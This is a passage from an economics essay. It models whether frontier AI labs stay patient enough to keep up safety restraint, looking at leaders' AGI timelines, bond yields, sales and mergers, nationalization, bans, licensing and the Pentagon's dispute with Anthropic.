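| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | About even odds of powerful AI in one to three years | 0.35 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | Early superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away | 0.35, if this is a median |
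| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | At least a 60% chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | 0.35 or more |

Musk's forecast is the only one with a final date. Someone who took it literally and thought the game ended then would expect restraint to unravel. But in 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. People who move the date each time it approaches behave much as if they faced a constant hazard of the game ending, because the end always looks equally close.

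The other leaders' forecasts have mostly held steady or shortened. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the trend continued for "only a year or two longer". Hassabis gave a forecast of five to ten years in 2025. In October 2025 Altman announced a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The figure for Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

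These forecasts describe different events, and none of the leaders was forecasting the end of competition between labs. A model that trains its successor, for instance, might start the most intense part of the race. The forecasts may also be shorter than what the leaders privately expect, because short timelines attract investors and staff and help Amodei's case for quick regulation.

Anthropic has also told investors in its prospectus that its models already write much of its code and do more and more of its research, "including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz read the filing as making this loop of AI improving AI the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company would lose to rivals if it failed to close the loop. Anthropic also acknowledged that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly"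 than the matching safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A company that expects research to speed up like this will put a high value on a short lead, which raises T as well as h.

### Do leaders act on their forecasts?

Leaders who expected money or past conduct to stop mattering in two years would behave differently from leaders who expected an ordinary future. Anthropic's compute contracts run to 2045, but their length is weak evidence that its leaders expect an ordinary future, because a promise to pay in 2040 costs nothing to someone who thinks money will be worthless by then. Amodei's refusal to buy a trillion dollars' worth of computing for 2027 is stronger evidence, because someone who was sure of powerful AI by then would have bought it. He wanted his company to survive if he was wrong by a year, which suggests that he takes longer timelines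 seriously.

The financial forecast OpenAI showed investors in July 2026 also continues to 2030, well after the date the company set for an automated researcher. In that forecast, customers still choose between suppliers, and OpenAI still needs their trust.

Hiring gives mixed evidence about whether labs expect short timelines. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to about 8,000 by the end of the year. A lab that expected to automate most of its work soon would have less reason to hire so many people, though a salesperson can bring in more than they cost within months. WIRED reported that in 2025 Meta offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. Meta disputed the report. Paying that much at the start makes sense if the next year matters far more than the fourth, or if a rival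 is making similar offers.

Musk told podcast listeners in January 2026 not to worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years, because it wouldn't matter. A few months earlier he had pressed Tesla's shareholders to approve a pay package that takes ten years to earn in full. He said he wanted the voting power more than the money, but that power is valuable only if Tesla still matters in ten years.

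The leaders' actions suggest longer or less certain timelines than their statements do. A hazard of 0.35 is therefore probably too high for most of them, even if the arrival of advanced AI would end the game.

### Would advanced AI end the game?

Advanced AI would count fully as a hazard if it made money worthless, let one winner take everything regardless of past conduct, or killed everyone. But it could also leave the labs selling much more valuable products to customers and governments who remember how each lab behaved, which would raise γ, the growth of stakes.

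Suppose the breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.35 a year and multiplies the profits at stake by M. The required return is 0.15 and the response delay is eighteen months. The table shows the share of the present value of those profits that comes after the delay. This share serves as δ.

| Profits at stake after the breakthrough | Effective discount factor |
|---|---|
| Nothing (M = 0) | 0.47 |
| A quarter of today's | 0.64 |
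| The same as today | 0.80 |
| Ten times today's | 0.92 |

The same forecast can therefore put a lab below the threshold in the basic game or far above it. A lab that expects ten times the profits after a breakthrough is more patient than one that expects no breakthrough. M can be large only if the punishment still works after the breakthrough. Punishment by customers plausibly will, because they will be even more wary of a careless supplier of very powerful systems. Punishment by rivals is less likely to work, because a lab that has pulled far ahead may no longer care what they do.

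OpenAI gave its early investors a reason to think that M might be close to zero. It began taking outside investment in 2019 through a company that capped investors' returns. The company's operating agreement advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it might be difficult to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

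The warning was partly a legal precaution, and it appeared beside a notice that the company might never make a profit. OpenAI's later contracts treat AGI as less final. Microsoft's original licence excluded any technology that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI, so under that contract the game ended at AGI. The agreement the two companies signed in October 2025 gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models made after AGI. In 2025 investors also exchanged their capped-return stakes for ordinary shares, which are worth buying only if money keeps its value.

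M should measure what the profits are worth to the owners, which grows more slowly than the dollar amount because an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. If a lab's profits and its owners' other wealth both rise tenfold, M may be only about 1.

### What interest rates suggest

Economists express the same idea in a formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

r = θ + σg.

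Here θ (theta) is people's pure preference for having things sooner, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ (sigma) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With θ = 0.01 and σ = 1, expected growth of 30% a year would mean a real interest rate of 31%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest.

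Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which grew out of a 2023 essay. They added that a high risk of extinction would also raise rates, since people who may not be alive later have less reason to save. So if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real rates should have been high whether they expected it to go well or badly, but rates were low.

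In 2025, thirty-year US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year above inflation. Even if that entire yield compensated investors for a constant yearly chance that money becomes worthless, the median date for that event would be about 28 years away. The lab leaders' forecasts range from about one year to about five.

Rates might also move when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Their sample contains few releases, and other news in those weeks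 could also have moved yields.

Investors may be wrong. Someone who expects transformative AI can bet on rising rates, but will profit only if other investors come to agree while money is still useful, so the few who are convinced may not move prices much. Bond yields also can't be used to estimate the chance that one lab defeats the others while money keeps its value. Restraint depends on the beliefs of the people who control the labs, and a founder with enough votes can act on a two-year timeline even if the bond market implies a much longer one.

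Economic growth that raises a lab's future profits also raises the return its owners require. If the lab's profits grow in line with the economy, so that γ = g, then r − γ = θ + (σ − 1)g. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel. At σ = 2, faster growth makes the lab less patient, and growth of 30% gives r − γ = 0.31. A lab is more patient than this if its profits grow faster than its owners' consumption, which seems likely in the early years.

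### Leaders' own lives

Some leaders may be in a hurry because they will eventually die. The heads of the main labs are between their early forties and mid-fifties, so their chance of dying in a given year is below 1%, and adding it to h makes almost no difference. The risk would matter more if advanced AI could cure ageing, because a leader who died before it arrived would lose far more than a few decades of life.

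Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examined this trade-off for people now alive, leaving aside future generations. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If life expectancy were all that mattered, someone with 40 years left who expected 1,400 years if all went well would accept up to a 97% chance of catastrophe if the only alternative was never building it.

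The labs can also build the system later, after more safety work. A selfish leader gains from waiting another year if that year's work reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than m(1 − p), where m is the leader's yearly chance of dying and p is the current chance of catastrophe. If m is 0.5% and p is 20%, the work only has to cut the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 6% yearly chance of dying would need a cut of nearly 5 points. Fear of death therefore gives a middle-aged leader little reason to skip a few months of useful testing. Bostrom's models often favour moving quickly until the system is ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

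Leaders may also be thinking of other people's lives. Amodei has said that his father died of an illness that became mostly curable a few years later. Someone moved by that kind of loss would want to go faster, and a higher δ would not change their reasons, because each month of delay means lost lives now as well as lost profits.

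## A change of owner: sale, merger or nationalization

A lab's leaders may expect the competition to last for decades and still doubt that they will own the lab for that long, because another company might buy it or a government might take it over. The effect on their patience depends on what they expect to receive in return. If they expect a fair price, they gain from protecting the lab's reputation until the sale, but if they expect nothing, they may as well exploit that reputation while they still own the lab.

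### Using up what someone may take away

Economic research on losing an asset without compensation comes largely from studies of natural resources. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon 1997, published in a journal in 2000) models an investor who requires a yearly return r and has a probability π of losing the asset each year. A dollar of profit next year is then worth (1 − π) / (1 + r) dollars today, so π works like the hazard h.

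If r is 5% and ownership is safe, it pays to leave a forest standing as long as the timber gains more than 5% a year in value. With a 10% chance each year of losing the forest, the timber has to gain almost 17%, so the owner fells trees earlier and replants less. Oil is different because extracting it requires first paying for exploration and equipment, which a government could also seize. Owners who fear seizure might therefore pump oil more slowly.

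To test this, Bohn and Deacon built an index of ownership security for each country from its type of government and its record of events such as revolutions, purges and assassinations. They weighted each factor by its effect on the country's overall investment. A fall of one standard deviation in security went with an extra loss of 2.3% of forest over five years, about half the average change. A change of the same size altered oil drilling by 46% and production by 25%, and less secure countries drilled and produced less.

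The forest result is less reliable than the oil results. Its estimate halved and lost statistical significance when Bohn and Deacon used a method less sensitive to extreme cases. The oil results come mainly from comparing countries, but within Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was especially insecure, production sped up when the risk rose.

A lab's reputation is like the forest, because its owners can run it down without investing anything, while its next model is like the oil field, which takes investment to exploit. A lab that expected a government to seize it without payment would test its current models less but also spend less on training new ones, which would slow the race. Labs are not cutting their spending, which suggests that their leaders expect either to keep their companies or to be compensated for losing them. Anthropic's long computing contracts are weaker evidence, because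 a new owner would probably take them over.

### What restrains a government

Governments used to seize foreign companies quite often. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, cite a count of at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries that had to give up their businesses between 1960 and 1976. Their paper, published in 1994, is about how a company and a state can keep an agreement that no court will enforce.

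In their model, the company invests in each period, and the state then either takes its agreed share of the output or takes everything. If it takes everything, the company never invests again. In one example, an investment of I produces either 4√I or nothing, with equal chances. The most profitable investment is 1, which produces 2 on average and so earns a profit of 1. Suppose the company promises the state all of that profit, as a payment of 2 whenever the investment succeeds. In a good year the state can take 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take 2 and receive an average of 1 in every later period. It does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

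2 + δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 4,

which means that δ must be at least 2/3. At δ = 0.5, the company can safely invest only 0.44, because a larger output would tempt the state too much.

The company earns more if it starts with a small investment, pays the state nothing at first and promises larger payments later. As those payments come closer, the state has more to lose by breaking the agreement, and the company can safely invest more. Some real companies also invest in steps, such as Imperial Oil, which split a Canadian tar-sands project into six stages after a change in government energy policy.

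A government that seized a frontier lab would get its existing models but would need its researchers, who can resign, to build better ones. Officials who expect each new model to be much more useful than the last therefore have a reason to leave the labs alone. But Thomas and Worrall note that in a known final period the state would certainly take everything, and officials who thought the next model would be decisive would be in much the same position. So the risk of seizure is probably highest when the labs' leaders expect the competition to end.

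### Selling a good name

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, showed how an owner with no future in the business can still have a reason to deal honestly. A seller whom customers trust earns 1 by dealing honestly or 2 by cheating. Each seller is in business for only one period, so losing future customers is no deterrent. But suppose the seller has to buy the firm's name for a price p and can sell it for the same price at the end of the period, unless cheating has made it worthless. Honest dealing then earns −p + 1 + p = 1 and cheating earns 2 − p, so the seller is honest if p exceeds 1.

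The name has this value only because each buyer expects the next one to pay for it. If customers stopped trusting names, p would be zero and sellers would cheat.

The argument applies to a lab only if a buyer can find out how the lab has behaved and will pay less for one that has behaved badly. Customers must also keep trusting the lab under its new owner, or the buyer has no reason to pay for its reputation.

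In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) found that business names with good reputations always have buyers if customers can't see that the owner has changed. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), he found that, under the same condition, owners close to retirement have as much reason to work hard as young ones. These results may not apply to frontier labs, because customers would notice if one were sold.

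Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, showed that a reputation can survive a sale that customers notice. Their example is a German doctor who retires and sells the practice. Privately insured patients bring in more money, and a good new doctor will keep them while a bad one will soon lose them. A practice with many such patients is therefore worth more to good doctors, so they outbid bad ones, and patients are right to stay. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also found that customers can rationally keep trusting a name after they see its owner sell it.

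*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a market in which firms buy and sell names. Incompetent firms tend to buy either very good names, which they run down, or very bad ones, while competent firms are most likely to buy average names and improve them. If AI labs were sold on such a market, the owners of a careful lab would have good reason to stay careful until the sale, but the highest bidder might be a company that planned to profit from customers' trust until it ran out.

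A market for company names also delays the reward for good conduct. In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008), successful owners earn less from a good name while they run the business and more when they sell it. The total is the same but comes later, so owners who discount the future are worse off. A lab owner who counts on a sale therefore needs more patience to behave well than one who benefits from a good reputation every year.

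### Hiring the team and leaving the company behind

In several deals since 2024, a large technology company has hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the start-up. These deals are faster than takeovers and attract less attention from antitrust authorities.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection had promoted its chatbot, Pi, as kind and safe, and had joined the largest labs in making safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses. Suleyman brought his personal reputation to Microsoft, where he became head of consumer AI, but users' trust in Pi did not transfer to the company.

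Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024 is a better test of whether earlier carelessness lowers the price owners receive. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google in 2021. The deal valued the company at about two and a half times its 2023 valuation. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. He had died about five months before the deal, but the public did not know of the case then, and nothing suggests that it lowered the price.

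The mother also sued the founders and Google, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and several others. The founders and the buyer therefore bore some of the cost, but through the courts. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, which suggests Google cared more about his skill than about Character.AI's record with children.

Such deals can reward staff very unevenly, as happened at Windsurf, which made a coding assistant. In July 2025, after OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers and to license its technology. Most of the roughly 250 other employees stood to get little. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company and promised all of them a share of the proceeds. Staff who expect a buyer to pay only for the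 best researchers have less reason to protect the company's reputation.

A sale to a rival can also destroy a company's reputation. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. OpenAI and Google then moved to end their work with Scale because, regardless of its past conduct, they did not want a competitor's partner to see their data.

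Applying the test for a hazard to these deals means comparing a careful start-up with a careless one. The buyer pays for people and technology, and the careless start-up's researchers may be just as skilled, so most of the careful company's advantage disappears in the deal. If skipping tests had also let the careless company build better technology, it would get a higher price, and the prospect of such a deal would raise both h and T, the payoff for cutting corners.

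People known for caution can benefit from that reputation after they leave a company. A reputation for taking safety seriously helped Anthropic's founders raise money after they left OpenAI. A researcher who may change employers several times has more reason to protect their own reputation than their employer's.

Microsoft came close to taking on most of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board agreed within days to reinstate him. A move of this size is less likely now, because OpenAI's staff own shares worth far more than in 2023, and those shares would lose most of their value if everyone left.

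### Mergers

Few companies could afford to buy OpenAI or Anthropic, each worth more than $1 trillion, and antitrust authorities would probably object to most of those that could. Anthropic's founders and trust could also refuse a sale. In February 2025 OpenAI's board turned down a bid of $97.4 billion from a group led by Elon Musk.

In February 2026 Musk's SpaceX acquired his AI lab, xAI, in exchange for shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so former xAI shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. Suppose a fault in an xAI model came to light after the merger and cost the company money. Unless the price already reflected the fault, former xAI shareholders would bear only a fifth of this punishment, and SpaceX's previous shareholders would bear the rest. Musk would escape much less of it, because he owned a large part of both companies. Someone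 with the same percentage of each would bear the same loss as before.

The price probably did not reflect xAI's conduct. In the weeks before the merger, people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries had opened investigations. The merger nonetheless valued xAI at $20 billion more than its January funding round had. But Musk controlled both sides of the deal, so the price does not show what an independent buyer would have paid.

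A merger between labs could also make restraint easier by leaving fewer of them. In the basic model of tacit collusion, going from five firms to four lowers the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation from 0.80 to 0.75. OpenAI promised something similar to a merger in its 2018 charter, where it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. During the crisis of November 2023, its board also reportedly asked Anthropic about merging, and Anthropic declined. xAI's merger with SpaceX did not reduce the number of labs because SpaceX did not have a competing one.

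### Proposals for government ownership

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with defence contractors, with the labs joining more or less voluntarily. He did not expect literal nationalization to be necessary.

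In February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The 1950 law lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence. When Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk instead. Dario Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its model as essential.

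President Trump confirmed in June that officials were considering government stakes in AI companies, according to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. Officials had reportedly discussed the idea with Altman for more than a year. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible participants, but Anthropic was staying out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

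In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer had already argued the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control, always with the same argument. Such calls are therefore weak evidence that a government will act on them.

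Altman said in early 2026 that he had long thought it might be better for a government project to build AGI, but that this did not look very likely on the current path. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Neither they nor Aschenbrenner, who gave a date, put a probability on nationalization, so any figure for the hazard is a guess.

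### What owners would keep

The forms of government control differ greatly in how much they would shorten a lab's horizon. An order under the Defense Production Act would leave the owners in place and pay the company for its work, so it would add almost nothing to h. The order could still discourage restraint. Suppose officials penalize a lab for refusing their requests, so that it loses one unit per period when it and the other labs all hold back. R then falls from 3 to 2, and the threshold δ* rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The dispute with Anthropic concerned the uses of its models, not how carefully it tested them, but a government in a hurry might also object to slow testing.

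An existing government stake does not change the threshold δ*, because it reduces the other owners' T, R and P in the same proportion. But if owners expect the state to take half of their shares later without paying, they keep all of today's gain from cutting corners and bear only half of the losses after the transfer. A government stake might also make officials reluctant to punish the lab, because punishment would reduce the fund's income and voters' dividends.

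If the US government took over a whole lab, the Constitution would require it to pay just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. When the government took control of the telephone network in 1918, it compensated the companies and returned the network a year later. Owners of a careful lab would get more than owners of a careless one to the extent that investors could tell the two apart. If the careless lab's faults were discovered only after the purchase, taxpayers would bear the loss.

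The leaders' later influence might also depend on their record. Officials who merged the labs into one project would have to choose someone to run it. If leaders expected them to choose the head of the most capable lab, they would have more reason to move fast, which would increase T. They would have more reason to be careful if they expected officials to choose someone they could trust with a dangerous system.

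The table compares these events with a sale and a hiring deal. It assumes that each event has an even chance of happening within five years (a yearly rate of 0.14), that owners require a return of 0.15, and that they face a one-year response delay. φ is the share of a careful lab's advantage that would survive the event. The values are rough guesses.

| Event | φ | Added to h | Effective δ |
|---|---|---|---|
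| None | – | 0 | 0.86 |
| Sale to a well-informed buyer | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Compulsory purchase at market value | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| State takes half the shares without paying | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Hiring deal | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Seizure of the whole lab without payment | 0 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

Even the last row is well above the basic threshold of 0.5, and a 50% chance of seizure without payment within five years is surely too high for an American lab. A change of owner could matter more at a lab already close to its threshold. It would also matter more if the risk were concentrated in a few months, as it would be if officials waited until a decisive system was almost ready. But a leader who already counts the arrival of such a system as the end of the game should not add a separate hazard for the government's reaction to it.

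## Restrictive regulation and forced withdrawal

A government can stop a lab's owners from selling its best model without taking the lab from them. The effect on the lab's patience depends on whether the rule treats careful and careless labs alike. A good record becomes more valuable if it makes a licence easier to get, but worthless if every lab is banned. Rules that keep out newcomers protect existing labs' profits, but only some of them give a lab a reason to be careful.

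### Bans that fall on every lab

If the labs see a 30% chance that a ban will close them all within two years, the annual hazard rate h is about 0.18 higher. With a required return of 0.15 and a one-year response delay, δ falls from 0.86 to 0.72, which is still high enough for restraint in the basic game. A ban with a fixed starting date does more damage to restraint, because the labs know which period is the last.

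The prospect of a ban can also speed up the activity it is meant to stop. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this effect the green paradox and argued that it applies to fossil fuels in *Public Policies against Global Warming* (2008). Suppose an owner can sell a barrel of oil for $60 today or $66 next year, and the interest rate is 5%. Next year's price is worth about $63 today, so the owner waits. If there is a 20% chance that a ban will stop all sales next year, waiting is worth only about $50, so the owner sells now. When every owner does this, the price falls and people burn more oil this year than they would have without the threat of a ban.

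The evidence for the paradox is mixed. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, studied American power plants between 1990, when Congress passed limits on sulphur pollution, and 1995, when the limits took effect. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, but the plants did not burn more high-sulphur coal. Lueck and Michael (2003) found clearer evidence of a rush in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*. American law restricts logging where the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines, has settled. In North Carolina, owners whose land lay near woodpecker colonies were more likely to log it, and they cut their trees younger.

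A lab that expects a ban can't sell next year's model early, because it doesn't exist yet. Labs probably already train models about as fast as their supply of chips allows, so the easiest way to release a model before the ban would be to shorten testing. The temptation is strongest if the ban exempts models already on the market. A lab that releases a model the day before the ban could then keep selling it for years, while a lab still testing its model could not. This raises T, the payoff for cutting corners. Lawmakers could avoid the rush by exempting only models released before they announced the ban.

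A more distant ban might slow the labs down. A lab that expects a ban in five years will expect less use from a new data centre, so it may build fewer, much as owners with insecure property drilled less for oil in Bohn and Deacon's data.

The most sweeping ban before the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Its restrictions would apply to labs regardless of their safety conduct or political loyalty. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

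The ban's effect on patience depends on which products labs could still sell. If it covered today's models, as Reason's headline suggests, it would count as a hazard. If it stopped only superintelligence, labs would go on selling ordinary models to customers who remembered how each lab had behaved, and the ban would remove the decisive breakthrough that some leaders expect to end the competition. If such a ban were reliable, it would raise δ from 0.44 to 0.93 for the founder in the earlier example, who expected a breakthrough at a rate of 0.5 a year. The years before the ban took effect would be dangerous for the reasons Sinn gave, and a ban that labs expected Congress to repeal would only postpone the race.

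### Licences and good records

A regulator can make past conduct matter by treating firms with good records more leniently. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why many American firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines small. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict one. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group and can move back by passing an inspection there.

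For example, suppose obeying the rules costs a firm 10 a year and the fine for breaking them is 20. Each year the regulator inspects one in ten firms in the lenient group and four in ten in the strict group. The expected fine in the strict group is 8, which is less than the cost of obeying, so the fine alone would not make a firm obey. But a firm that passes an inspection returns to the lenient group, where it can break the rules for an expected fine of 2 a year. This makes obeying in the strict group worthwhile if the firm's yearly discount factor is at least 0.48. A less patient firm would break the rules and pay the occasional fine.

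In this example, firms in the lenient group break the rules, which no regulator could accept from a lab whose model might cause a catastrophe. It would be better to reward a good record with a shorter wait for approval and keep the same tests for everyone.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a different kind of licence, modelled on American aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing-power threshold for its usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could worsen those risks. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. If this keeps careless models off the market, a lab can't profit early from them, so even a lab with a δ of zero has a reason to have its models tested.

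Critics doubt that the labs want rules this strict. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that Anthropic opposed a Californian safety bill in 2024 and backed a weaker one in 2025. Lansing also cites a Politico report that Anthropic was privately promoting a federal bill under which the government could block a model if there was an imminent risk of its killing more than 50 people. That condition is much harder to meet than failing a safety test, so a lab could skimp on safety considerably without having its model blocked.

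### Rules that keep out newcomers

Testing and licensing cost money, so they may discourage new competitors. Economists have long argued that protected profits make firms careful. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) found that large American banks with more market power held more capital and were less likely to fail. For decades, regulators had limited the number of banks, which made a banking charter valuable. As competition increased, charters lost value, and banks took more risks with depositors' money because they had less to lose.

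The argument depends on whether a careless lab loses the protected profits. Suppose a rule against newcomers gives each lab one extra unit per period, whatever it does. T, R and P rise from 5, 3 and 1 to 6, 4 and 2, and the threshold is (6 − 4) / (6 − 2) = 0.5, as before. The extra unit cancels because a careless lab gets it too. A reckless bank, by contrast, could fail and lose its charter. If a careless lab lost its licence and earned nothing afterwards, P would be 0 instead of 2, and the threshold would fall to (6 − 4) / 6 = 0.33.

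Keeping newcomers out also lowers the risk, described by Ivaldi and colleagues, that an outsider drives out the existing firms. But an American licence can't stop a Chinese lab from giving its model away to users elsewhere. And if customers have few other suppliers, they may stay with a lab after it has been careless, which weakens the punishment that the protected profits were meant to support.

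### Restraint to head off a law

A hazard that stays the same whatever the labs do makes them less patient. A hazard that rises when they cut corners works as a threat, and can do the opposite. To compare the two, let δ_R be a lab's discount factor after a year of restraint and δ_C its discount factor after a year of corner-cutting, each including the chance that the government closes the lab for good. With the grim trigger, restraint is at least as good when

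R / (1 − δ_R) ≥ T + δ_C P / (1 − δ_C).

The table uses the basic payoffs, a required return of 0.15 and periods of one year. It leaves out anything one lab would gain from another's closure.

| Yearly chance of closure after restraint | Yearly chance of closure after corner-cutting | Value of holding back | Value of cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 50% | 13.3 | 5.8 |
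| 30% | 30% | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 10% | 7.5 | 8.4 |

In the first row, the labs are likely to be closed whatever they do, and they cut corners. In the second, they are likely to be closed only if they cut corners, and holding back is worth more than twice as much.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that restrain themselves to prevent a law. Voters must pay to organise and lobby for a law, so they don't campaign if the firms have already given them most of what they want. In a simplified version, a law is worth 10 to voters and the campaign costs them 4. If the firms voluntarily provide protection worth 6, a law would add only 4, so voters gain nothing by campaigning. If the campaign costs 2, the firms have to provide 8. If it costs more than 10, voters wouldn't campaign anyway, so the firms provide nothing.

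To test this, Maxwell and colleagues compared releases of toxic chemicals across American states from 1988 to 1992. They used membership of conservation groups to measure how easily voters could organise. Releases fell faster in states with more members. This fits the theory, but those states may also have had stricter officials or cleaner industries, which could explain the result.

Voluntary programmes also attract firms that want the credit for joining without the expense of complying. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme American chemical makers adopted after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members of the programme, which then had no outside inspections or penalties, reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

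The labs made a similar promise on 29 September 2026, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The terms are the same for all six, whatever their records or politics. Outside auditors are an improvement on Responsible Care as King and Lenox found it, but they will shorten the response delay only if someone outside the company learns what they find.

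A lab that restrains itself to prevent a restrictive law also protects its rivals, who may not restrain themselves as a result. This free-riding is less of a problem if a single scandal would be enough to bring about the law, because each lab then has to consider that its own carelessness could lead to restrictions on all of them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government took more action against Anthropic than against any other lab, so its case is the main test of whether officials punish carelessness. After Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, the Pentagon's supply-chain label excluded it from defence work, and Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, Nolan reported.

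Judges have disagreed about the government's motive. In August, District Judge Rita Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one in a parallel case to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the restrictions built into Anthropic's model, Claude, and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge objected that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

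Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

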